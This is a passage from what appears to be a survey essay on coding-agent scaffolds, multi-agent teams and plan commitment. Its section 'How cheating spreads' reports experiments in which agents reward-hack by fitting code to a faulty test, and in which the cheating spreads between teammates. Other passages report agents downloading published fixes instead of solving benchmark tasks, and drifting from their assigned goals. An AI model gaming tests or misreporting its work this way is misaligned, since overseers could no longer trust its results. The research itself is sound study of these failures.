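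### When the scaffold matters a great deal

Some studies report far larger effects. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, in which the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of a small set of repair tasks with SWE-agent and 34 per cent with a generalist scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46 per cent and 12 per cent, respectively.

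Part of the explanation is how well each scaffold connects to the benchmark. Liu and Han point out that one harness in Claw-SWE-Bench scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with the full one. A bad connection can stop a model from solving most of the tasks it otherwise could. Once the model can reliably read files, run commands and submit its work, further engineering adds much less, at least on repair tasks.

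Stronger models may still benefit from a more elaborate scaffold on larger jobs. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on ten models. On repair tasks, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. On ProgramBench, where the agent must write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code.

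To find out why, Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. File tools raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.6 points. Sub-agents written for this kind of task, such as one that compared the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 5.9. General-purpose sub-agents for design, coding and testing lowered it. Much of the gain thus came from people building their knowledge of the task into the scaffold, as TacAir-Soar's developers built theirs into its rules.

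Hu and colleagues also ran the models with their built-in reasoning switched off, which may have made the scaffold more valuable. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on their hardest tasks, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose slightly in the two larger harnesses. The drop amounts to only five tasks, so the result is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with a harness partly replacing reasoning that the model doesn't do itself.

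### Parts that shrank and parts that grew

Fan and colleagues tested individual components on three Nemotron-3 models of increasing size and on Mistral-Medium-3.5. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the average cost per task, all with a 128,000-token context window.

| Model | Full harness | Without planning | Shell commands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
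| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

The planning component was a task list that the model kept up to date and the harness repeated in every prompt. It nearly doubled the smallest model's score, mainly because that model otherwise tended to stop before editing anything. It did not improve the two strongest models' scores, but it cut their costs by about 30 per cent because they spent fewer steps rechecking finished work. A plan can also keep an agent on a poor approach. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 discovered at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was weak, and submitted it anyway.

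Claude Code now leaves out its task-tracking tools for some models unless the programmer asks for them. Special tools for reading and editing files have also become less necessary for many models. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, removed its shell, or used a release from a year earlier.

Mistral-Medium-3.5 is the exception in the table. It lost 23 points without the file tools, although it was about as strong as the largest Nemotron model when it had them. About a third of its shell-only runs ended without editing any file. So general ability isn't enough to predict which tools a model needs.

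Compaction helped most when the context window was small. With a window of 32,000 tokens, it raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 points, because most runs without it overflowed the window and ended. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.7 points. The cheapest method first replaced old tool outputs with short placeholders and asked the model for a summary only if that didn't free enough room. Fan and colleagues also tried storing the removed outputs so that the model could retrieve them, but the models rarely did and accuracy didn't improve.

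Hu and colleagues found that compaction lowered Qwen3.7-Max's ProgramBench score by 4.9 points and cut prompt tokens by more than half. They think it discarded requirements that the agent needed later. The two results are consistent if compaction is worthwhile mainly when the agent would otherwise run out of context.

Other parts of the scaffold have grown. Claude Code has permission modes, hooks, saved copies of files, sub-agents, skills that load on demand and a search tool for finding other tools. These features let people run agents for longer on real projects without watching every step, though few of them would raise a score on a benchmark where each agent works alone on one bug in a sandbox.

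### How skills moved into the weights

In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more arithmetic problems if the prompt contained worked solutions or an instruction to think step by step. Developers later trained models to reason this way by default. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts its weights to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were early models trained this way.

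Tool use similarly moved from prompting to training. ReAct taught it with examples in the prompt. Toolformer, a 2023 system from Meta, trained a model to decide when to call a calculator or a search engine. Meta had a model insert possible calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. Developers can now train a model inside a working scaffold, using a project's tests to check its work, so that it learns to search, edit and test from complete attempts at a task. Such a model doesn't need a prompt like AutoGPT's, which required its thoughts and one command in a fixed format.

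A model that has learned to run the tests after an edit no longer needs a planning module to trigger that step. This resembles the way Harpy's builders compiled in advance the knowledge that Hearsay-II had to combine again for every sentence.

Training a language model differs from compiling Harpy's network in several ways. Harpy's compiler worked from a grammar and a dictionary that people could read, so an engineer could correct a wrong pronunciation and compile the network again. Training works from examples of success, and nobody can correct a single unwanted behavior in the weights in the same way.

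A trained skill may also be tied to the scaffold in which the model learned it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that developers reportedly optimize some models for particular harnesses. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while untuned models varied far less. When Fan and colleagues gave the smallest Nemotron model only shell commands, 66 per cent of its runs on a set of terminal tasks ended after it called unavailable tools. Harpy's network, by contrast, never had to match an outside set of tools.

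The main difference is that Harpy's network and the recording contained everything it needed to recognize a sentence, while a coding agent works on files that change after training ends. Training can teach a model to run the tests, but the result still has to come from outside the model.

### Temporary support or permanent boundary

On one view, scaffolds make up for weaknesses that better models won't have, and the history since AutoGPT supports this fairly well. Format instructions, special file viewers and forced plans all helped early or small models, but strong models now repair code about as well with just a shell and a loop. An elaborate scaffold can even be a drawback, because it uses tokens on every call and may steer a new model towards methods that suited an old one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that when the company Vercel cut an agent's tools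 from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

Jin and colleagues take the opposing view, but about different parts of the scaffold. They argue that the model should only propose actions, while a program outside it decides whether to allow them, carries them out and records what happened. Their reason is that someone has to be able to find out afterwards who authorized a deletion and what the agent ran, and that a benchmark score doesn't measure this. They do not claim that this design makes an agent safe.

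Liu and Han found the problem by accident. In their early experiments the agents had web access, and in 71 per cent of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models the agent downloaded the published repair from GitHub instead of working one out. They discarded those runs and blocked the network outside the agent. A more capable model might have found the published repair faster.

Verification is a less clear-cut case, because models increasingly test their own work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, runs that tested the program after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, with scaffold, programming language and length of run held constant. Testing may explain only part of the difference, because agents may also test more when the work is going well. If a model nearly always runs the tests, a compulsory check adds little work because it rarely sends the task back to the model, but it can still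 catch the runs where the model reports success without testing.

The boundary isn't fixed, however. Auto mode gives many permission decisions to a classifier, which is itself a model, so that people don't have to sit and approve every command. The classifier is still separate from the agent whose actions it checks, but it can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

The evidence favours gradually reducing the scaffold's advice. Developers should retest hints about how to plan or search with each new model, comparing them against a plain loop over repeated runs, and keep only those that still help. Permissions, saved state and the means of undoing changes belong outside the model even when the model is strong. In the billing example, a perfectly capable model still could not work out from its weights that the programmer wanted the database left alone, and after compaction the instruction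 might survive only in a file or rule that the scaffold keeps.

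## Teams of language-model agents

A coding agent such as Claude Code can hand a search to a sub-agent, and other products run several agents on the same job from the start. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives Claude Research and Grok 4 Heavy as examples. Teams use more tokens, so a fair test compares a team with one agent, or several agents working separately, given the same total number of tokens. Teams have often done worse in such tests. They have done best on long searches where a program can score every attempt.

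### Three arrangements

In a lead-and-workers team, one agent splits up the job, assigns the parts and combines the workers' reports. The workers receive messages only from the lead. A peer team has no lead, and the agents read each other's messages, either to argue towards a common answer or to share findings as they work. Agents in a blackboard team communicate only through a shared store, as Hearsay-II's modules did.

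Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, work out how many model calls each arrangement needs. One agent taking *k* steps makes about *k* calls, while *n* workers taking *k* steps in each of *r* rounds make about *rnk*, not counting the lead agent's calls. With three workers, two rounds and five steps, that is 30 calls instead of 5. On a fixed budget, each worker therefore has to stop much sooner than a lone agent would. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

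### A merger question and its handoffs

One benchmark that Kim and colleagues used consists of tasks for an entry-level financial analyst. In a run on a merger task, the lead agent gave regulation and news to one worker, company filings to another, and the effect on operations to a third. The version below adds invented details to show what can go wrong at each handoff.

The user asks how much debt the buyer will have after the merger, and adds that figures from before March don't count because the company has since corrected its accounts. The lead writes three short assignments. It includes the March cutoff only in the assignment about filings, so the other two workers never receive it. The news worker and the filings worker then both look up the purchase price, because neither can see what the other is doing.

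The filings worker finds a debt of $4.2 billion, which excludes leases according to a footnote. It reports the number to the lead without the footnote. The news worker reports $4.9 billion, from a February article that included leases. The lead has two figures for "debt" and cannot tell from the reports that they differ in date and definition. It can use another round to ask, or it can pick one figure, in which case the user has no reason to doubt the number they get.

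A lone agent would have had the March rule, the footnote and the article in one context, at least until the scaffold compacted it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) bases a formal version of this argument on the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the right answer, *X* is the evidence a worker read and *M* is the report it wrote from that evidence, then

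*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarizing evidence can't add information about the answer and may remove some. However, the inequality doesn't cover how well a model uses a long context, and a worker may get more out of a short, relevant one.

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentAsk, a scheme that sorts handoff failures into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. The missing March rule is a data gap, and the two meanings of "debt" look like referential drift. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, report something close to a capability gap in a customer-service team they built. The lead agent planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, which only another agent had. When the lead ordered a change to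 the database, that agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time.

### Teams against one agent

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. The teams were a lead agent with workers, a group of peers, a hybrid of the two, and independent agents whose outputs the system simply joined together. All had the same prompts and tools, and matched reasoning budgets. The table gives average success rates. Those marked "about" come from the percentage changes the researchers report.

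| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (lead and workers) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | about 56% (independent) |
| Terminal tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (lead and workers) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
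| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The financial tasks split naturally into parts that several workers can research at once, but the Minecraft tasks do not. A lone agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing the diorite and crafting the wall. A lead-and-workers team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only one agent did useful work.

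Across all six benchmarks, lead-and-workers teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3 and 46.6 per cent) but took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents. Kim and colleagues also report that the teams had less than a third as many successes per token. Since the success rates were nearly equal, the teams must have used far more tokens. The matched budget therefore evidently didn't cover everything the agents read and wrote, and the comparison may favour the teams.

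The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each combination had only 20 tasks, leaving an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way. The statistical interaction behind the threshold is also no longer significant when the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks.

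Yang and Shi ran a preregistered test of the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Their team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The lead agent's lack of information about the tools may explain part of these results. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it, so their results are stronger evidence against this team than against teams in general.

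A single run of one agent can also be too weak a baseline for a team. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single run and the study had also sampled the model several times. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared against the repeated samples. In a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, for example, a single run averaged 67.0 per cent and a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, but a simple vote on the five agents' answers before the debate got 74.7 per cent.

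### Ten small teams instead of one big one

The strongest recent evidence for teams comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They used 12 long tasks, ranging from fast code for graphics chips to formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could use a program to score its attempts. With a budget of 100 agents, they compared 100 separate agents with ten teams of ten peers, with each team sharing a forum. On four tasks they also tried one team of 100. They judged each setup only by its best result.

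The ten teams beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27 per cent higher on average. They also beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. A simple model explains why. If scores are roughly normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* attempts is

*μ* + *σa_N*,

where *a_N* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a graph, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best scores are therefore

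- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

Dividing 100 agents into teams of ten leaves 10 results to choose from instead of 100, but raises the average score enough to make up for it. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so there is nothing to choose from. Its members also copy each other and tend to settle on one approach. Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100, although the researchers ran each of these sizes only a few times.

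Adding a lead made the teams worse on the three tasks that Wang and colleagues report. Workers waited for the lead and learned of each other's findings only through it. On one task, the best of ten teams with a lead scored 68.4, below the leaderless teams' average of 76.5. The lead did well on the financial benchmark, probably because those tasks had obvious parts to hand out. In an optimization task, the agents have to discover which approaches are worth pursuing.

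The method depends on a reliable scorer, since otherwise somebody has to work out which team did best. Teams can also be slow. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams wrote better programs than solo agents but took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long when the lead waited for its workers.

### Failures in real runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed 1,642 records of runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure and grouped them into three categories:

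- *Specification and design*, for example an agent disobeying the task's instructions.
- *Misalignment between agents*, for example an agent withholding information, ignoring a colleague's input or carrying on when it should have asked a question.
- *Verification and termination*, for example a team stopping early or approving a wrong result.

Human coders agreed well on these labels, with a kappa score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model that did the same labelling reached 0.77.

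The frameworks ran on models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, so the study's failure rates are out of date. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the categories to newer models and found consistently fewer failures with Gemini-3-Flash than with the other two models it compared. The categories are still useful. A better model might have guessed what the customer-service team's database tools required, but the fault lay in what the designers let the lead see.

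*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show which habits cause harm. The same habits may be just as common in successful runs.

### How cheating spreads

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from a teammate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

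Four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

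Seeing a cheat makes agents much more likely to cheat, but the gap between 4 and 94 per cent probably exaggerates the effect. Teammates work on the same problem, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead the others to cheat too. Vaid avoided this bias in other experiments by controlling what the record contained. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

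Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. Warnings worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After an honest teammate's warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted".

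Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Agents saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent where planted honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record.

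A test of single agents would have produced the figure of 7 per cent and missed all of this. Even that low rate matters more in a team. If 16 agents each have an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.93¹⁶ = 69 per cent,

and once a faulty check accepts that cheat, the 7 per cent no longer applies to the others. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings. What changed was the other text the agent read. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of other agents. Such tests should include some bad work that the grader has wrongly accepted.

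Cheating does not spread to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other work.

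### Blackboards since Hearsay-II

The record in these experiments and the forum that Wang and colleagues used both resemble a blackboard, and some recent systems use the name. Each entry in Hearsay-II had a fixed format, with a rating and links to the evidence below it. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), the agents write the output of their language models on the board, and each agent chosen to act receives the whole board in its prompt. This design is easy to extend, but the agents have to read a lot of text. If eight agents each add 500 tokens a round, the board holds 16,000 tokens at the start of the fifth round, and together they read 128,000 tokens in that round.

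*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes other systems' poor results as they grow to such unlimited reading. Its own system, ScaleMAS, kept improving with more agents, up to 128.

Hearsay-II's scheduler used a formula to choose the next task. The 2025 system has a language model choose which agents act, and *ARIADNE* (2026) describes blackboards on which agents volunteer. ScaleMAS assigns no jobs. When one of its eight agents failed at every step, the group scored 19.4 per cent, the same as the other seven scored without it. The agents don't wait for one another, so a missing one can't strand the rest the way the crashed scout stranded Tambe's simulated helicopters. The drawback of using a language model as the scheduler is that nobody can recalculate its choice the way an engineer could recalculate Hearsay-II's priorities.

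Ratings are harder to trust in agent teams than they were in Hearsay-II. Its builders could check ratings against the words a speaker had said, and found them unreliable for single words. An agent's statement that it is 90 per cent sure is itself generated text, and later agents may treat it as evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that committed to a confident probability because no later stage checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial. In another case, criticism from peers eliminated a correct minority view. When three agents repeat a claim they read on the board, they add no evidence for it. Hearsay-II's links would have revealed the common source, which free text often omits.

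A rating from outside the agents is better, provided the check behind it is sound. In one run that Wang and colleagues studied, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes, which was sensible because a program had scored it. In the other experiments, where the check was faulty, the same readiness to copy spread cheating. Vaid suggests labelling code "accepted" only after it has passed hidden tests. Correcting the label later helps less. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

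## Which integration problems have returned

Seven integration problems recur in the cases from Hearsay-II to today's agent teams. Current agents have largely solved one of them, how to choose the next step. Shared representation, retrieval and the overhead of learning have changed form. Commitment, faults between modules and evaluation of the whole system have returned.

| Problem | In the earlier systems | In current agents | Outcome |
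|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | CALO's parts needed a common ontology | Parts exchange ordinary text and may interpret it differently | Changed |
| Choice of next step | Hearsay-II calculated priorities; Soar ranked operators | The model usually chooses | Largely solved for single agents |
| Retrieval | Heavy past use could make ACT-R recall an outdated fact | Search can still return an outdated note, but agents can keep the full record | Changed |
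| Commitment | Simulated helicopters waited indefinitely for a crashed scout | Agents drift from their goals or pursue impossible ones | Returned |
| Learning cost | Some of Soar's learned rules slowed it down | Lists of saved skills lengthen every prompt | Changed |
| Faults between modules | One missed signal stopped Remote Agent's plan | Handoffs lose conditions, and test results outlast the code they tested | Returned |
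| Evaluation of the whole | One RADAR tool could affect the score on an unrelated task | The model's contribution is hard to separate from the scaffold's | Returned |

"Largely solved" applies to a strong model working alone, which can repair most programs in standard tests with just a shell and a loop. In teams, having a lead agent assign the work made some long searches worse. The entry on learning cost is the least certain, because there is little evidence on how large a skill library can get before it does harm.

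Faults between modules are the clearest example of a problem that has returned. Remote Agent's deadlock had nothing to do with how much knowledge its modules contained, and a better model would not stop a scaffold from accepting an old test result. Evaluation has become easier in one respect, because researchers can run an agent on hundreds of tasks without recruiting anyone. In RADAR's trials, each score took a person two hours. Commitment needs a longer discussion because none of the cases was mainly about it.

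### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known account of commitment in AI is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) traces it to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning, which Anand Rao, Michael Georgeff and others turned into a formal theory. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world. Desires are outcomes it might pursue, and intentions are the goals and plans it has adopted.

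Suppose an assistant has to get its user to a meeting in another city and plans to book the 9 a.m. flight. That intention narrows its later choices, so it looks for a 7 a.m. taxi and stops comparing trains. If it reconsidered every option at every step, it might never book anything.

An agent also needs a rule for when to drop an intention. Under blind commitment, the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. Under single-minded commitment, it also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible, for example because the airline has cancelled the flight. Under open-minded commitment, it also drops the intention if the goal no longer matters, for example because the client has called off the meeting.

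*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies this to language-model agents. The model may propose goals and plans, but explicit rules determine when the agent adopts one, whether conditions still support it, and when it must decide again. Many designs lack such rules. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) found that intentions produced by machine learning remain mostly implicit and hard to inspect.

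### Bold and cautious agents

Reconsidering a plan takes time, so an agent can do it too often as well as too rarely. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and the agent scores by reaching them in time. The earlier paper *Introducing the Tileworld* had proposed that the best strategy for deciding when to deliberate depends largely on the environment.

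Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and the cautious agents did better when it changed quickly.

For example, suppose a hole is eight squares away, and planning and moving one square each take one unit of time. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 9 units, while a cautious agent, which plans before every move, arrives after 16. But if the hole disappears after the first move, the bold agent still walks the remaining seven squares, while the cautious agent can turn to another hole at once.

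Language-model agents face a similar trade-off. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, suggest that an agent should make a new plan only if

*V*(new plan) − *V*(old plan) > *C*_tokens + *C*_latency + *C*_noise,

where *V* is the expected future reward and the costs are the text generated, the delay and the erratic behaviour that comes from changing plans too often. They had Llama-3.3-70B plan at different fixed intervals in a survival game and a graph-search task. Intermediate intervals beat both planning at every step and never planning. In the graph task, the agent that always planned retraced its steps the most. Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably. Training did, and a much smaller model trained this way scored slightly higher than the 70B model in the game with 85 per cent less text.

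In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested a bolder agent, which wrote a complete plan and replanned only when a step failed. On about 3,000 questions that required looking up facts, it was about as accurate as an agent that decided one step at a time, and it used between a third and half as many tokens. Kinny and Georgeff's results would suggest this outcome, because the databases did not change while the agent worked.

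*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite in a simulated grid world, where updating the plan every five steps instead of every step cut the success rate by 14.96 per cent. However, the model had learned to update at every step, so the longer interval also departed from its training. No single interval suits every agent, and a rule such as "replan after a failure" works only if the agent can detect the failure.

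### Drifting from the goal

In many language-model agents, the goal is a few sentences near the start of a growing text. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well four models kept to such a goal. Each model managed a simulated share portfolio and was told either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. It then received news stories and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but none contained an instruction to switch.

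The drift score compared the share of the budget that went into suitable investments with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the score was 0.2. With a simple statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its one and only goal reduced drift considerably. All four models drifted to some degree, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, kept almost entirely to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

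Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) found almost no drift in the 2025 models it tested. But when these models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, many continued its mistakes. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the prompt made clear that the budget included shares the fund already held. Every takeover started from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the size of the effect may not generalize.

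Menon and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which models keep pursuing a goal that has been replaced. After 15 steps of a 25-step run, they replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximizing profit. Qwen3-235B had earlier abandoned its stated goal by copying GPT-4o-mini's drift, so in both tests it followed its history over its current goal. A BDI agent stores its current intention separately from its history, which would make such a change explicit.

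Some scaffolds now protect part of the goal. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to choose when to summarize its work, and always keeps the original task unchanged. An instruction that the user added later would be kept only if the summary included it. Long histories can also affect an agent's manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested models at different points in 57 real coding sessions and found that even leading models could drift from their usual assistant persona.

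### Settling too soon and not giving up

An agent can also commit too early to a mistaken interpretation. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama-3.1-70B as a ReAct agent ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The more similar the model's internal activations were across runs at the fourth step, the less the runs tended to vary in length (correlation −0.35). The pattern disappeared on hard questions, and much of it arose because the runs had retrieved the same evidence.

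The agent's activations could be similar even when its answer was wrong. On 21 questions, it kept giving much the same answer and the grader marked it wrong, yet the activations were about as similar as on questions it answered correctly. Some of the 21 answers were probably right, because this grading method gave an overall accuracy of 70 per cent, whereas a corrected method gave 92 per cent in a later experiment with the same agent. The study therefore shows that an agent can consistently give a wrong answer, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

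Agents are also bad at recognizing when to give up. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) introduced 50 planning tasks, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a formal model hidden from the agents. Agents and planners recognized an impossible task in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts. They also almost never called a possible task impossible, so their behaviour was close to blind commitment. Adding a critic or a memory of past reflections to ReAct did not improve its results.

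The best system solved 78 per cent of the possible tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance, but no agent solved more than 40 per cent when acting step by step. An agent could have requested the full description, written the same plan and carried it out, so acting was not inherently harder. But agents often acted without checking the current state, and most failures came from an action that was not allowed at that point. At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was old by then, so stronger models may do better.

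### Does ReAct lack a commitment step?

Wray and colleagues treat commitment as a cognitive design pattern, their term for a function or kind of memory that recurs across architectures. In this pattern, an agent generates candidates, commits to one and later reconsiders the choice, which it may keep, drop or make a candidate again. Soar does this with operators and BDI agents do it with plans, using different algorithms. Wray and colleagues argue that ReAct has no explicit commitment step, and ask whether adding one would improve its results.

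Their description of ReAct is accurate. A thought may contain a plan, but ReAct adds it to the context like any other thought. Nothing specifies when to abandon the plan or makes later actions follow it. Claude Code's task list comes closer to solving this because the scaffold stores it, but the list still needs rules for when the agent should change it.

It is less clear whether a commitment step would help. In the closest test, Mehta and Datta told their ReAct agent at the third step to commit to a reasoning strategy. Its run length varied 28 per cent less than with a neutral instruction of the same length. It also varied 15 per cent less than with plain ReAct, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy was 90.8 per cent with the commitment instruction and 92.3 per cent with plain ReAct.

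Plain ReAct's high accuracy left little room for improvement. The instruction was also a weak form of commitment, because it had no release condition and the scaffold did not enforce it. The result is evidence against simply telling a model to commit, but not against recording commitments outside the model.

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) provides better evidence for keeping such a record. Suppose an agent has filtered hotels by location and then by rating, and the user now asks for somewhere near the airport instead. The location results are out of date, and so are the rating results, because the agent chose them from hotels in the wrong place. But a model that judges each step separately may keep the rating results, since the user hasn't changed the rating requirement.

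Chowdhury proves that a fixed rule cannot always avoid both outdated results and unnecessary work if it considers only a step's own requirement. His alternative uses the model once to identify what kind of change the user has made. Ordinary code then uses a record of the dependencies between steps to determine what to keep, repair or discard. In 188 artificial cases, this method achieved all the possible savings with each of three models. When GPT-4o judged the steps separately, it achieved 28 per cent of the possible savings and reused outdated results 30 times.

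On a travel-planning benchmark, GPT-4o's separate judgments achieved 44 per cent of the savings, while the single question achieved all of them when the requests followed a template and 90 per cent when they were reworded. The requests were artificial, and the method fails if the record of dependencies is incomplete or an action has effects the agent can't undo. None of these studies compares ReAct with and without a stored intention and release rules on the same long tasks, so Wray and colleagues' question remains open.

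### Mechanisms without their connections

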